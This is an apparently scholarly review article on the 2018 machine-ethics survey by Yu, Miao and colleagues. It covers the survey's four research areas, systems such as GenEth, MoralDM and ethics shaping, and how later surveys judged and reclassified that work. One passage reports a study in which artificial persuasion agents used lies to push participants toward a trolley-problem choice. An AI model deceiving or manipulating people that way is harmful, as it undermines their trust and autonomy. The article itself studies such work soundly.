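# The 2018 Classification of Machine Ethics by Han Yu, Chunyan Miao and Colleagues, and Its Reception

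## What the 2018 survey covered and how it divided the field

Machine ethics is the part of AI research that tries to make machines behave ethically. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, defined its concern as how machines act towards human users and perhaps towards other machines. In July 2018 six computer scientists, Han Yu, Zhiqi Shen, Chunyan Miao, Cyril Leung, Victor Lesser and Qiang Yang, published *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, a seven-page overview of the technical side of this work. It appeared in the survey track of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Stockholm, and they posted a version on the preprint server arXiv in December. They sorted the research into four areas. Two of these are ethical decisions by a single agent and ethical decisions by a group of agents. An agent is anything that perceives and acts, such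 as a program, a robot or, in some of the papers, a person.

The paper came largely out of Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore. Miao, the third of its six authors, was a senior figure there. She founded LILY, a research centre on technology for older people, and led the effort to set up NTU's joint institute with the Chinese company Alibaba (Su and Leong, *Ageing well with AI*, 2022). Yu, the first author, held a postdoctoral fellowship at LILY from 2015 to 2018, according to his biographical page, *Yu, Han (于涵)*. The paper does not state who did what, so Miao's share in the classification is unknown. Neither Yu nor Miao worked mainly on machine ethics. Miao's projects include smart homes and fitness games that help to detect Parkinson's disease, according to NTU's *Virtual tool, real impact* (2019). Yu's work centres on federated learning, a way of training a shared model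 without pooling everyone's data.

### The gap and the choice of papers

Yu and colleagues justified their survey by pointing to a gap in the literature. Existing surveys, they wrote, dealt mostly with the psychological, social and legal sides of the subject, and the latest one on technical approaches dated from 2006 and covered only single agents. That survey, McLaren's *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning*, described a few programs briefly and only two in detail, both of which solve new problems by comparing them with stored earlier ones. The gap did exist, at least among journal and conference surveys, but Yu and colleagues overlooked the coverage in Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2008), which they cite only for the remark that ethical decision-making has long been a grand challenge for AI.

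Yu, Miao and their colleagues drew on four leading AI conferences (AAAI, AAMAS, ECAI and IJCAI) and on "well-known journals". They gave no search terms, no rule for inclusion and no number of papers considered. Their table classifying the field lists twenty references. Fourteen come from the four conferences, including eight from AAAI; five are journal articles, and one comes from a new conference on AI, ethics and society. None comes from NeurIPS or ICML, the main machine-learning conferences. One paper dates from 2008 and the rest from 2014 to 2018, so the table includes almost nothing from the years just after McLaren's article. It seems best to read the table as a selection of recent work that they found informative, and to be careful about drawing conclusions from the number of papers in each category.

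### The terms

Yu and colleagues adopted an existing threefold division of ethics. Under consequentialism, an agent is ethical if and only if it compares the consequences of its options and chooses the one with the morally best results. Under deontology, it must respect the obligations, duties and rights that apply to the situation. Under virtue ethics, it must act and think according to moral values such as bravery or justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) illustrates the contrast with a case in which someone plainly needs help. A utilitarian, the best-known kind of consequentialist, will say that helping maximises well-being, a deontologist that a moral rule requires it, and a virtue ethicist that it would be charitable or benevolent.

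A philosopher would object to parts of the survey's descriptions of deontology and virtue ethics. Yu and colleagues write that deontological agents follow established social norms, but a deontologist can think an established norm wicked. They also write that virtuous agents should show an inner drive to be perceived favourably by others, but a person who helps in order to look good is the standard example of someone who lacks the relevant virtue.

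Value alignment, a related term, refers to research on making AI systems act in accordance with human values and intentions. In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which the survey covers, Wu and Lin (2017) describe alignment as the property of an agent that can only pursue goals beneficial to humans. Yu and colleagues never use the phrase, although several of the methods they review would count as alignment research.

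### The four areas

| Area | What it takes in | References |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring ethical dilemmas | Systems that help researchers understand what people prefer in ethical dilemmas | 3 |
| Individual ethical decision frameworks | General methods by which one agent judges the ethics of its own actions and those of other agents | 8 |
| Collective ethical decision frameworks | General methods by which several agents reach a collective decision that is ethical | 5 |
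| Ethics in human-AI interactions | Frameworks that bring ethical considerations into agents whose purpose is to influence people | 4 |

The counts are the same in the preprint and the conference proceedings. The proceedings version cites two more papers, one on multi-agent organisations and one on reputation ratings, but neither is in the table. Both share authors with the survey. The count of five for collective frameworks is slightly high, since it includes two papers by Munindar Singh with the same title, a journal article and a five-page conference paper.

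The survey uses different criteria to define its categories. Individual and collective frameworks differ in the number of parties to the decision. Exploring dilemmas is a stage of research that comes before any decision, and human-AI interaction is defined by the agent's purpose. Some work therefore belongs in two categories.

Exploring dilemmas comes first because a designer has to know what the hard cases are, and what would count as a good answer, before building anything. GenEth (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) is a program that puts such dilemmas to ethicists. In one, a driver keeps drifting out of lane on an empty road, and the ethicists decide whether the car's automatic controls should take over. Taking over scores +1 on staying in lane and −1 on respect for the driver's autonomy, and leaving the driver alone scores the reverse. The ethicists prefer taking over, so GenEth records the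 better action's scores minus the worse one's, which gives +2 on lane-keeping and −2 on autonomy. In another case, the driver moves into a clear lane to get around an object, and the ethicists prefer that the controls not take over.

GenEth infers a principle from such cases by inductive logic programming, a technique for learning logical rules from examples. It starts with a principle under which every action counts as preferable to every other. It then raises the minimum scores step by step until the principle excludes every choice the ethicists rejected, and adds an alternative clause whenever this would also exclude a choice they endorsed. After the two cases above, an action counts as preferable if it gains at least one point on lane-keeping, or if it loses no more than one point each on lane-keeping and autonomy. If two cases with identical scores get opposite verdicts, the program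 detects the contradiction, and the ethicists have to supply a missing feature or a finer scale.

Anderson and Anderson held that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. The Moral Machine, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology website, instead collects the public's judgments about whom a malfunctioning self-driving car should spare. Yu and colleagues report three million participants and a general preference for saving more lives. They also cite work by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, who found that more people want other people's cars to sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians than want their own car to do so. Yu and colleagues warn that what people say they prefer often differs from what they do, so it remains unclear how far such answers reflect real choices.

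GenEth could equally be classed as an individual framework. Anderson and Anderson intended machines to use the learned principle to rank their possible actions and choose the next one, which is very close to the survey's definition of that category.

The oldest entry under that heading is MoralDM, which Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues described in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (2008). They built it to reproduce the psychological finding that people often refuse to trade away what psychologists call sacred or protected values, such as human life, whatever the gain. In one scenario, a convoy is carrying food to a refugee camp during a famine. Diverting it to a second, larger camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Participants in the original experiment tended not to divert it.

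MoralDM takes in the scenario in simplified English, which is then translated, partly by hand, into logical formulas. The program adds up the outcomes, +900 for diverting the convoy and −900 for doing nothing, and checks whether a sacred value is at stake. If not, it picks the option with the higher total. If so, it becomes less sensitive to quantity, treats the two totals as roughly equal and picks the option that does not violate the value, here inaction, unless the totals still differ by an order of magnitude, in which case it picks the option with the higher one. An analogy module also compares the structure of the new case with that of every case already solved and adopts the decision that the most matches support. MoralDM follows the rules when they disagree with the analogies, and if only one method produces an answer, it uses that answer.

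MoralDM agreed with the human subjects in all eight scenarios of one test and in eleven of twelve in another. In the larger test, its rules alone produced eight of the matching answers, and analogy produced three more where the rules had gaps. In all eight scenarios of the first test, the subjects had chosen the option with the smaller total benefit. MoralDM is a model of how people judge. Yu and colleagues present it as a way for an agent to resolve dilemmas, which requires a further argument that a machine ought to share people's reluctance to divert the convoy.

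Yu and colleagues also mistakenly credit MoralDM's successor, by Blass and Forbus (2015), with adding "structure mapping", the comparison of cases by their relational structure. MoralDM had used it from the start. In *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, Blass and Forbus objected that matching a new case against all known ones is computationally intractable for a memory of human size, and they tested a different way of retrieving cases.

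Ethics shaping, the method of Wu and Lin, needs neither written rules nor solved dilemmas. It applies to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The designer writes a reward for the task only, say fetching milk quickly. A second term, learned from records of human behaviour, is then added to it:

- If the agent is more likely than humans to take an action, and humans almost never take it, the term is a penalty.
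- If the agent is less likely than humans to take an action, and humans nearly always take it, the term is a bonus.
- Otherwise it is zero.

The penalty or bonus grows with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Wu and Lin assume that most people behave ethically whatever they are doing, so the records can show ordinary activities, such as walking or shopping, instead of the agent's task.

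In Wu and Lin's first experiment, a robot crosses a ten-by-ten grid to reach some milk. Sixteen babies are in the way, five of them crying. The task reward is 20 for reaching the milk and −1 for every other step, regardless of the babies, and 48,620 routes tie for shortest. With ethics shaping, the robot learned to go round the quiet babies and comfort the crying ones. It comforted more of them than the humans in the data did, apparently because reinforcement learning plans further ahead. But Wu and Lin simulated those humans as random walkers who obeyed two rules about babies with a probability of 0.95. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover ethical rules planted in the data, but not whether real records of behaviour contain such rules in a usable form. Rarity may also be a poor sign of wrongdoing, since many harmless actions are rare. Yu and colleagues repeat the assumption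 that most behaviour is ethical without mentioning that the data were artificial.

Other entries in this area take quite different approaches. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, for instance, address the "other agents" in the definition by having an agent judge its fellows with no, partial or full information about their state and knowledge.

The survey's part on collective frameworks opens with Ugo Pagallo's view that a society of such agents would not be good enough without norms, which are rules of expected behaviour, and further rules for changing them. Singh proposed to govern groups of people and programs through norms of this kind. Noothigattu and colleagues proposed a system that learns models of people's preferences from Moral Machine data and decides by a kind of vote among those models. Greene and colleagues imagined a population of agents in which some weigh the options by duties and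 others by consequences or virtues, before a voting procedure combines their verdicts. They assumed that each agent already has an individual framework.

The human-AI interaction group concerns how a machine may influence people, rather than what it should decide. Stock, Guerini and Pianesi studied persuasion agents, programs that try to change people's behaviour. In their trolley problem, pushing a bystander onto the track would save five others, and either a station master or an artificial agent urged the participant to do it, using emotional appeals, arguments or lies. According to Yu and colleagues' summary, participants had a strong prior dislike of the artificial persuader, and arguments and lies worked better than emotional appeals. One of the other three papers in this group, on personalised online teaching, is by Yu, Miao, Leung and a fourth author. Another, by Battaglino and Damiano,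 gives agents shame and reproach as responses to violated values, and Yu and colleagues note that its decision process resembles the individual frameworks.

### The authors' verdict on the field

Yu and colleagues concluded that most work had gone into individual frameworks that combine rules with examples. Their table only partly supports this, since individual frameworks account for eight of its twenty references, which is the largest group but not a majority. Combining rules with examples also describes MoralDM and its successor better than it describes ethics shaping, which learns from examples alone. Yu and colleagues wrote that voting-based methods for collective decisions had appeared, but that much work remained on how agents should represent ethical preferences.

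Greene and colleagues note that in an ordinary election many voters choose among a few candidates, whereas in an ethical decision the possible actions can vastly outnumber the agents. The actions may also share morally relevant features, so that a preference about one bears on others, and agents may report their preferences incompletely or imprecisely. Yu and colleagues also asked for more data on dilemmas from people of different cultures, machines that can explain their decisions in terms of human ethics, and some defence against people who exploit a machine's ethical constraints. They give the example of a child using a can of spray paint to disable an autonomous gun that will not fire on children.

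## How later surveys cited and judged it

Crossref, a registry where publishers record their articles and references, counted 117 citations of the 2018 survey in a record indexed on 31 March 2026. That is about fifteen a year, a respectable number for a seven-page paper in a small field. The true number is probably higher, because Crossref misses citations from many preprints, theses and workshop papers. It counts only the references that publishers deposit and that it can match to the article.

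The count treats all citations alike. A paper adds one to the total whether it adopts the four areas as its framework, rejects them, or only mentions the survey in a string of three references. Five citing works from 2020 to 2026 give a better idea of how the survey was used. Three are reviews of machine ethics or of ethical theory in computing, one is a survey of alignment research, and one presents a benchmark for learning agents. They are too few to represent all 117, and they probably overstate how much attention the survey received, because a review is more likely than other papers to discuss an earlier one.

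### The criticisms by Tolmeijer and colleagues

The most detailed criticism came from Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), a group of philosophers and computer scientists in Zürich. Their survey, *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, reviews machines with some form of ethical theory built into them. They acknowledge that *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* overlaps with their survey, but object that it does not systematically apply its classification of ethical theories to the papers it covers. They also object that it extends beyond implementation to the consequences of ethical AI and people's interaction with it.

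The first complaint is fair, because Yu and colleagues introduce consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics on their first page but then sort the papers by other criteria. They mention the theories only occasionally after that, as when they call Noothigattu and colleagues' voting system consequentialist. Their table doesn't show which of the eight individual frameworks follow rules and which weigh outcomes.

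The second complaint reflects a difference in purpose. Tolmeijer and colleagues excluded papers that report people's moral judgments without using them in a machine, and general proposals without implementation details. Those criteria would rule out the opinion research by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, and probably Greene and colleagues' sketch of agents that vote. Yu and colleagues had reason to include such work because they regarded the study of dilemmas as the first step in building an ethical system.

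Tolmeijer and colleagues also criticise one earlier work for "mixing different dimensions", by which they mean putting technical approach and ethical theory into one category. They have just cited that work alongside two others, including the 2018 survey, but the criticism does not apply to the survey. Its four areas do rest on a mixture of criteria, but they do not combine technical approach with ethical theory.

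Tolmeijer and colleagues also object that none of the three works applied its classification extensively and systematically, so nobody had verified the categories against papers from the field. This is a little harsh on Yu and colleagues, whose table assigns twenty references to the four areas. Still, the table is a weak test of the categories, since Yu and colleagues chose the papers themselves and may have chosen ones that fit.

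The Zürich group's own procedure was much more thorough. They searched eight databases for the word "implementation" together with any of seven names for the field, such as "machine ethics", "roboethics" and "artificial moral agents". The searches returned 706 results, presumably including some duplicates, and 37 met the criteria. The group then checked related work and other publications by the same first authors until they found nothing new that qualified. They ended with 49 papers describing 48 machines.

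Two philosophers and a computer scientist then assigned the papers to ethical theories and discussed their disagreements over several rounds. They never agreed on four papers, which they labelled "Ambiguous". They also sent a draft to 45 researchers whose systems they had classified. Eighteen replied, and twelve of them proposed changes or additional citations, mostly minor.

Nobody could carry out and report all of this in a seven-page conference paper like the 2018 survey, and Yu and his five co-authors were all computer scientists. But even within the page limit, they could have given their search terms in a sentence and added the theory behind each paper to the table.

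Keyword searches can also miss relevant papers. Tolmeijer and colleagues got four results when they searched the AAAI conference's own library, but the 2018 table contains eight AAAI papers. They may have found some of the missing ones in other databases or by following references. Still, the low number suggests that papers at general AI conferences often do not use the field's vocabulary, and that someone who knows the proceedings can find papers that a search does not.

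### Coverage of ethical principles

Woodgate and Ajmeri judged the survey by its treatment of moral philosophy in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (2022, revised 2024). They were collecting the ethical principles that computer scientists had turned into usable rules, to help govern systems in which people and software agents act together. They described the 2018 survey as a high-level overview of such principles that does not cover the full extent of what they found and goes into less depth.

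Their own classification is larger, with 25 nodes, and they sort about sixty papers under twelve main principles. They list the 2018 survey under four: deontology, virtue ethics, consequentialism and utilitarianism. Yu and colleagues treat utilitarian ethics as another name for consequentialism, so the last two listings count one of their principles twice.

Woodgate and Ajmeri do not list the 2018 paper under the doctrine of double effect, which can permit a harm as a side effect of a good action while forbidding the same harm as a means. They cite a 2017 paper by Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia as an application of this doctrine and of Kantian ethics. Yu and colleagues include that 2017 paper in their table and describe in a long paragraph how its program simulates the outcomes of different actions, traces causes and effects, and combines an assessment of the consequences with a list of duties.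 They mention neither Kant nor double effect, so the complaint about depth holds even for a paper they described in detail.

Yu and colleagues cover ethical theory only in one short list in their introduction, and the contribution they claim is a taxonomy of techniques. Woodgate and Ajmeri do not assess that taxonomy when they compare the survey with their own work. This is a little surprising, because the governance of people and agents together, which they write about, is close to what the survey calls collective ethical decision-making. They might have been expected to use that category or explain what was wrong with it.

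Some of the vagueness came from the reviewed papers themselves. Woodgate and Ajmeri observe that many researchers refer to deontology or consequentialism without specifying which kind. Their three examples, papers by Cointe and colleagues, Greene and colleagues, and Anderson and Anderson, are all in the 2018 table. To sort them more finely, Yu and colleagues would have had to guess which kind the researchers meant.

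### Described in full, but not followed

Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed attempts to get ethical behaviour from reinforcement learning, and had to guess the ethical theory behind most of the papers because it was not stated. They counted a paper as deontological if its designers had encoded rules or social norms, even when the agent went on to maximise a numerical reward. If a paper did not explicitly mention any, they generally treated it as consequentialist. This method would satisfy Tolmeijer and colleagues' demand for a systematic application of ethical theory, but we can learn little from a label assigned by default about what the designers thought was right.

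Theirs is the fullest account of the 2018 classification among the five citing works. They name all four areas and the four conferences, and offer no criticism. But they say their search for papers largely followed Tolmeijer and colleagues, whose survey they call "the only systematic review in machine ethics". The 2018 survey does not qualify as one, because a systematic review must follow a stated search procedure and report it in enough detail for others to repeat.

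Vishwanath and colleagues based their search on that of Tolmeijer and colleagues. They kept all seven names for the field, replaced "implementation" with "reinforcement learning" and added "value alignment". They searched seven of the same eight databases, leaving out AAAI's. This produced 605 results, which they filtered for relevance, keeping only journal articles, conference papers and book chapters published before 4 January 2024. Their introduction gives the final number of papers as 62, but their method section gives it as 48.

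I think this reuse suggests why later authors could respect the 2018 survey without building on it.

Others could rerun Tolmeijer and colleagues' procedure on new papers, but Yu and colleagues provided four categories without a rule for finding the papers to put in them.

Vishwanath and colleagues add that the 2018 survey, Tolmeijer and colleagues' review and Nallur's *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) overlap significantly in the papers they include. This is doubtful for the 2018 survey and Nallur's. Nallur compares ten implementations, and only the one by Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier is also in the 2018 table. Two others come from later papers by teams in that table, one on a care robot that uses GenEth and one by Berreby and colleagues on causality.

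### Citations in passing

Other authors cite the survey only as a pointer to the field of machine ethics. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023, later revised), a long survey of alignment research, cites it twice, each time alongside Tolmeijer and colleagues' review and a 2019 article by Winfield and colleagues. Both citations support general statements about the aims of machine ethics. One statement is that the field concentrates on giving AI systems appropriate moral values, while much alignment research deals with human preferences of every kind. The other is that the field aims to build systems that comply with ethics.

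Neither passage mentions the four areas. Ji and colleagues then discuss four papers from the 2018 table, but under their own headings. They also describe ethics shaping as the manual design of reward functions, although Wu and Lin's method learns the additional reward from data. Yu and colleagues described the method correctly, so Ji and colleagues probably did not take their description from the 2018 survey.

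In *MoralityGym*, a more recent paper from the AAMAS conference, Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) built 98 small simulated problems, mostly variations on the trolley problem, to test whether learning agents respect a ranked list of moral norms. They cite the survey and a 2016 paper by Abel, MacGlashan and Littman for the statement that researchers are developing reinforcement learning agents that adhere to ethical principles.

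This is an odd use of the survey, because only one of the twenty references in the 2018 table, Wu and Lin's, proposes a reinforcement learning method. Rosen and colleagues do not cite the survey in their separate paragraph on machine ethics, where it would fit better. Wu and Lin's paper is relevant to the results, however, because its method, ethics shaping, is similar to how Rosen and colleagues trained their best-scoring agent. That agent learned from the task reward minus a weighted penalty for violating norms. The difference is that its penalty comes from norms that the designer writes down.

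### Omissions and the search for adopters

Several surveys that might have mentioned the 2018 classification do not. Nallur does not cite it, even though one of his seven points of comparison is whether systems consider a single agent or several. *An Overview of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists nine earlier reviews in its introduction, and the 2018 classification is not among them. This second omission means little, because the overview covers AI ethics at large and the nine reviews deal with matters such as privacy, fairness and published guidelines.

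The 2018 survey is not among the 45 references in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, and this omission is more telling. Vishwanath and Slavkovik presented the position paper at a Norwegian symposium in June 2025 to explain the two fields to AI researchers who work in neither. It cites three comprehensive surveys of machine ethics from around 2020, by Tolmeijer and colleagues, Nallur, and Cervantes and colleagues. For the directions the field has taken since, it cites *Computational Machine Ethics*, a 48-page journal survey that Zhong, Song, Limarga and Pagnucco published in 2025.

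Both had co-written the 2024 review that described all four areas, so they knew of the 2018 paper. Perhaps they thought that seven pages was too short to count as comprehensive, or that 2018 was too early to be "around the year 2020". Either would be a reasonable ground for leaving it out. Still, two of the three people who had described the classification most fully did not point newcomers to it a year later.

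None of the five citing works uses the four areas to organise its own material, and three searches of arXiv and two of the wider web found no survey that does. Those searches did not cover all 117 citing works or the later papers of Yu and Miao, who would be the most likely to reuse their own scheme, so another work may use it.

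## How other classifications sort the same research

Later researchers classified many of the papers in the 2018 table under other headings. The scheme that Tolmeijer and colleagues call the most influential in the field was published thirteen years before the 2018 survey.

### Where the ethics comes from

Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005), in *Artificial Morality*, divided the ways of building a moral machine into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches, the last of which combine the first two. A top-down designer picks an ethical theory, works out what a computer would need to follow it, and builds that. A bottom-up designer starts without a theory and sets up conditions in which the machine can acquire acceptable behaviour. Wallach (2007) named evolution, developmental psychology, theories of learning and ordinary engineering adjustments as inspirations for the bottom-up approach. If evolution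 hardwired some moral tendencies into people, researchers might be able to evolve them again in artificial life, although he conceded that evolving any complex agent inside a computer is hard.

Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* contains a second scheme, which ranks machines by their autonomy and their sensitivity to moral considerations. Operational morality is low on both, and full moral agency, which so far only human beings have, is high on both. Functional morality lies between them and describes machines that can detect that a situation matters morally and adjust their behaviour to avoid doing harm or neglecting a duty. A machine can have one of the two qualities without the other. MedEthEx, a program that advises on medical dilemmas, is sensitive to moral considerations but leaves the action to people. An aircraft's autopilot has considerable autonomy but no moral sensitivity.

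The middle range is very wide. Vishwanath and Slavkovik place today's self-driving cars in it because the cars' vision systems assess dangers and the cars plan their own routes. This seems generous, since a car could avoid a pedestrian the same way it avoids a bollard. Nearly every machine in the 2018 table would fall in the same range, so the ranking barely distinguishes them. Tolmeijer and colleagues left degrees of agency and autonomy out of their classification, partly because designers rarely discuss them.

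The threefold division is more useful here because it concerns where the moral standards come from, which the labels "individual" and "collective" leave open. A researcher can therefore combine the two schemes, and the 2018 table has an example of every combination:

- **Individual:** Berreby and colleagues write the ethics in as rules (top-down), Wu and Lin's agent learns it from human behaviour (bottom-up), and Conitzer and colleagues suggest combining an analysis based on game theory with learning from people's judgments (hybrid).
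- **Collective:** Singh's groups follow explicit norms written to a fixed template (top-down), Noothigattu and colleagues' system learns from the public's answers (bottom-up), and Greene and colleagues' agents would start with a few ethical rules and gradually learn more complex ones (hybrid).

Published surveys describe the approaches of Berreby, Wu and Lin, and Noothigattu in this way. The other three placements are inferences from the definitions. A later example of a collective hybrid is *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), on software that matches kidney donors with patients. The researchers asked members of the public which features are morally relevant and used the answers as a minimal theory for the algorithm, and they call the result a hybrid.

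Yu and colleagues could easily have added this second dimension to their table, but they mention neither of Wallach and Allen's schemes. Yet when they conclude that most work had gone into individual frameworks combining rules with examples, they are in effect claiming that hybrids were the most common. By contrast, most of the 49 papers that Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed took a top-down approach, and a little under a quarter were hybrids.

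Some of this disagreement is about definitions. MoralDM combines rules with examples, but Tolmeijer and colleagues count it as top-down because they treat reasoning from stored cases as applying knowledge people already have.

### Theory and technique

Tolmeijer and colleagues used the threefold division within a larger scheme of three dimensions, the first of which is the type of ethical theory. To the three theories in the 2018 survey they add particularism, the view that no general principle holds in every situation and each case needs its own assessment. A machine can also combine theories or be "configurable", meaning that whoever installs it chooses the theory. About half of the machines use a single theory, and none relies on virtue ethics alone.

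The second dimension covers choices that are neither philosophical nor technical:

- whether the approach is top-down, bottom-up or hybrid
- whether the design allows for machines with different ethics
- whether the work contributes a way of representing ethical knowledge, a way of selecting a model, a judgment or an action
- how the designers evaluated it
- whether it applies only to one domain, such as medicine

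Over half of the papers had no evaluation or only an informal one. The third dimension is technology, including the kind of reasoning, the form of the input and whether the code is available. Logic was the most common technique, and only about a tenth of the papers relied purely on learning.

This scheme uses "hybrid" to describe both a system's approach and its ethical theory. MoralDM is top-down in approach but hybrid in theory, because it respects sacred values when they are at stake and weighs consequences otherwise. GenEth, which infers principles from ethicists' verdicts, is hybrid in approach but purely deontological in theory.

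Approach and technology are worth separating because people easily confuse them. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) suggested that symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit statements, best suits top-down approaches, and that statistical methods and machine learning suit bottom-up ones. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but Tolmeijer and colleagues' tables include exceptions. Utilibot, a proposed household robot, is top-down because it follows utilitarianism, but it estimates the consequences of its actions with probabilistic models.

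None of the three dimensions records how many parties make the decision. The closest they come is the question about machines with different ethics, but a designer can allow for such machines without having them decide anything together. For example, Yu and colleagues call the work of Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier an individual framework because each agent makes its own judgments, while Tolmeijer and colleagues summarise it under the subheading "Multi-agent systems" because the agents also judge one another.

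Alignment researchers have tended to sort by mathematical method. In a short section of *AI Alignment*, Ji and colleagues divide what they call formal machine ethics into three groups. The first uses logic to express moral rules in a formal language or to prove that a system obeys them. The second uses reinforcement learning, or planning in similar settings. The third draws on game theory, the study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others do, and social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

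Ji and colleagues introduce the third group as a response to "multi-agent challenges", so it is the closest of the three to the 2018 survey's collective category. But they put Conitzer and colleagues' paper there with Noothigattu and colleagues' voting system, whereas Yu and colleagues had classed the first as individual and the second as collective. Conitzer and colleagues proposed representing moral dilemmas in extensive form, a tree that shows who can move at each point and what follows. They wanted to add "passive" actions so that the tree could express the idea that some acts are wrong whatever their results. Such a tree can have many players even if only one faces the dilemma. The game-theoretic heading does not cover the other half of their proposal, which was to train a program on human judgments of right and wrong.

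Ji and colleagues treat cooperative AI, which is research on preventing AI systems from behaving in uncooperative or collectively harmful ways, as a separate topic. The part they describe studies incentives, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by betraying the other, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Research on a group of agents could therefore come under either topic, depending on whether it examines their moral views or their incentives. The 2018 survey has only one category for groups, and most of its entries concern norms or votes.

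Ji and colleagues list Berreby and colleagues' program twice, first under logic and then under reinforcement learning, where they describe it as keeping ethical decisions separate from the reward function. The second listing is probably a mistake, since the program reasons by logic and does not learn from rewards. Ji and colleagues may have misread a sentence in the 2018 survey, in which Yu and colleagues call ethics shaping "similar in spirit" to Berreby and colleagues' work and then say that ethics shaping separates ethics from the design of the reward function. A hurried reader could take the last part to describe both. If so, Ji and colleagues drew on the survey more than their two passing citations suggest, but one ambiguous sentence is weak evidence for this.

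*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a more recent survey, mainly covers language models and the training they receive after first learning from text. It sorts this research by the diversity of people's preferences, by alignment priority and by change over time. Unlike the 2018 survey, it gives conflict between people its own category. The 2026 survey also reports that research on learning preferences has stronger mathematical guarantees than many studies of social interaction and long-term change.

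### Six papers compared

The table shows where six papers from the 2018 survey fall in these schemes. The theory and technology columns use Tolmeijer and colleagues' categories, and the last column uses Ji and colleagues'. An asterisk marks a placement inferred from the definitions because none of the surveys discussed here classifies the paper.

| Paper | 2018 survey | Approach | Ethical theory | Technology | Formal machine ethics |
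|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Anderson (GenEth) | Exploring dilemmas | Hybrid | Deontological | Logic and learning | Logic-based* |
| Cointe and colleagues | Individual | Top-down | Configurable | Logic | Logic-based* |
| Berreby and colleagues | Individual | Top-down or hybrid | Deontological and consequentialist | Logic | Logic-based and reinforcement learning |
| Wu and Lin | Individual | Bottom-up | Ambiguous | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |
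| Conitzer and colleagues | Individual | Hybrid* | Ambiguous* | Learning* | Game theory |
| Noothigattu and colleagues | Collective | Bottom-up | Deontological | Inductive logic and optimisation | Social choice, under game theory |

The four individual frameworks have little in common in the other columns. Wu and Lin's method uses the same approach as Noothigattu and colleagues' collective system but has nothing in common with Cointe and colleagues' individual one. A reader would therefore learn more about how a machine works from the other schemes than from the label "individual". Conitzer and colleagues' paper is hard to place, partly because it is a proposal rather than a working system and partly because Tolmeijer and colleagues' list of technologies has no entry for game theory.

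The surveys differ on how to classify Berreby and colleagues' approach. Tolmeijer and colleagues and Huang and colleagues count it as top-down. Woodgate and Ajmeri's *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022), another version of their survey of ethical principles, calls it a hybrid because the program supplements its rules with observations of the context. Top-down seems the better label, because even a machine with fixed rules needs facts to apply them to. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* includes those facts in its definition of a top-down approach. In a hybrid, at least some of the moral standards should come from experience.

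However, the agreement between Huang and colleagues and Tolmeijer and colleagues is only weak support for their placements. Huang and colleagues' lists of examples follow the order of Tolmeijer and colleagues' table, with some entries left out. They also repeat the earlier survey's most surprising choice, classifying as bottom-up a theorem prover for the logic of obligation by Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg. They cite the survey elsewhere and probably took the placements from it, so the two classifications reflect only one independent judgment for most of these papers.

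The classifications also disagree about Noothigattu and colleagues' system, which Yu and colleagues call consequentialist and Tolmeijer and colleagues call deontological. Neither label fits well, because the system learns people's preferences, which may be based on consequences, duties or no systematic theory.

### The old division and language models

Vishwanath and Slavkovik, Huang and colleagues, and Woodgate and Ajmeri all still use the categories top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. Other researchers have extended the terms to language models. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) presented Delphi, a model that learned to predict moral judgments from a large collection of crowdworkers' answers. Its creators described it as largely bottom-up and warned that it could absorb prejudices crowdworkers share. They cited Wallach and Allen in proposing top-down constraints to correct these prejudices,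 but left the details to future research.

*Principles2Plan* (2025) describes software that uses a language model to help people interpret ethical principles for a robot and turn them into plans of action. The paper notes that hybrid approaches still require a great deal of manual work to encode rules or examples, and that a language model can do some of this work. The model helps to write the rules, so it need not have learned any morality of its own.

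Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) apply the top-down and bottom-up categories most directly to language models, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. They classify Delphi as bottom-up and define top-down methods as ones that encode explicit moral rules. But their two examples of top-down work, CIVICS and ALI-Agent, do not meet this definition, because they test how models handle moral and social issues and do not put rules into a model.

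Alizadeh and colleagues' own method is harder to place in the scheme. They had four open language models mark moral claims as true or false, such as the claim that it is polite to quit a job without notice. Without using human labels, an algorithm starts with a few random labels and searches for a full set in which each label is predictable from the others and none contradict each other. On a sample of 2,024 everyday judgments, the labels it found matched the human ones at least 81% of the time for every model. This was as good as or better than training the models on human labels. The method did less well on questions about which of two outcomes is more pleasant, where one small model improved only from 52% to 60%.

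These scores measure agreement with the people who labelled the tests, and the models may have seen some of the test material in their original training. The results still make it hard to say where the ethics comes from, because no designer chose a theory and nobody supplied labelled moral examples for the method. The models' moral judgments presumably come from the human writing they were trained on. That could count as bottom-up, but then the term would apply to almost every language model and would do little to distinguish one from another.

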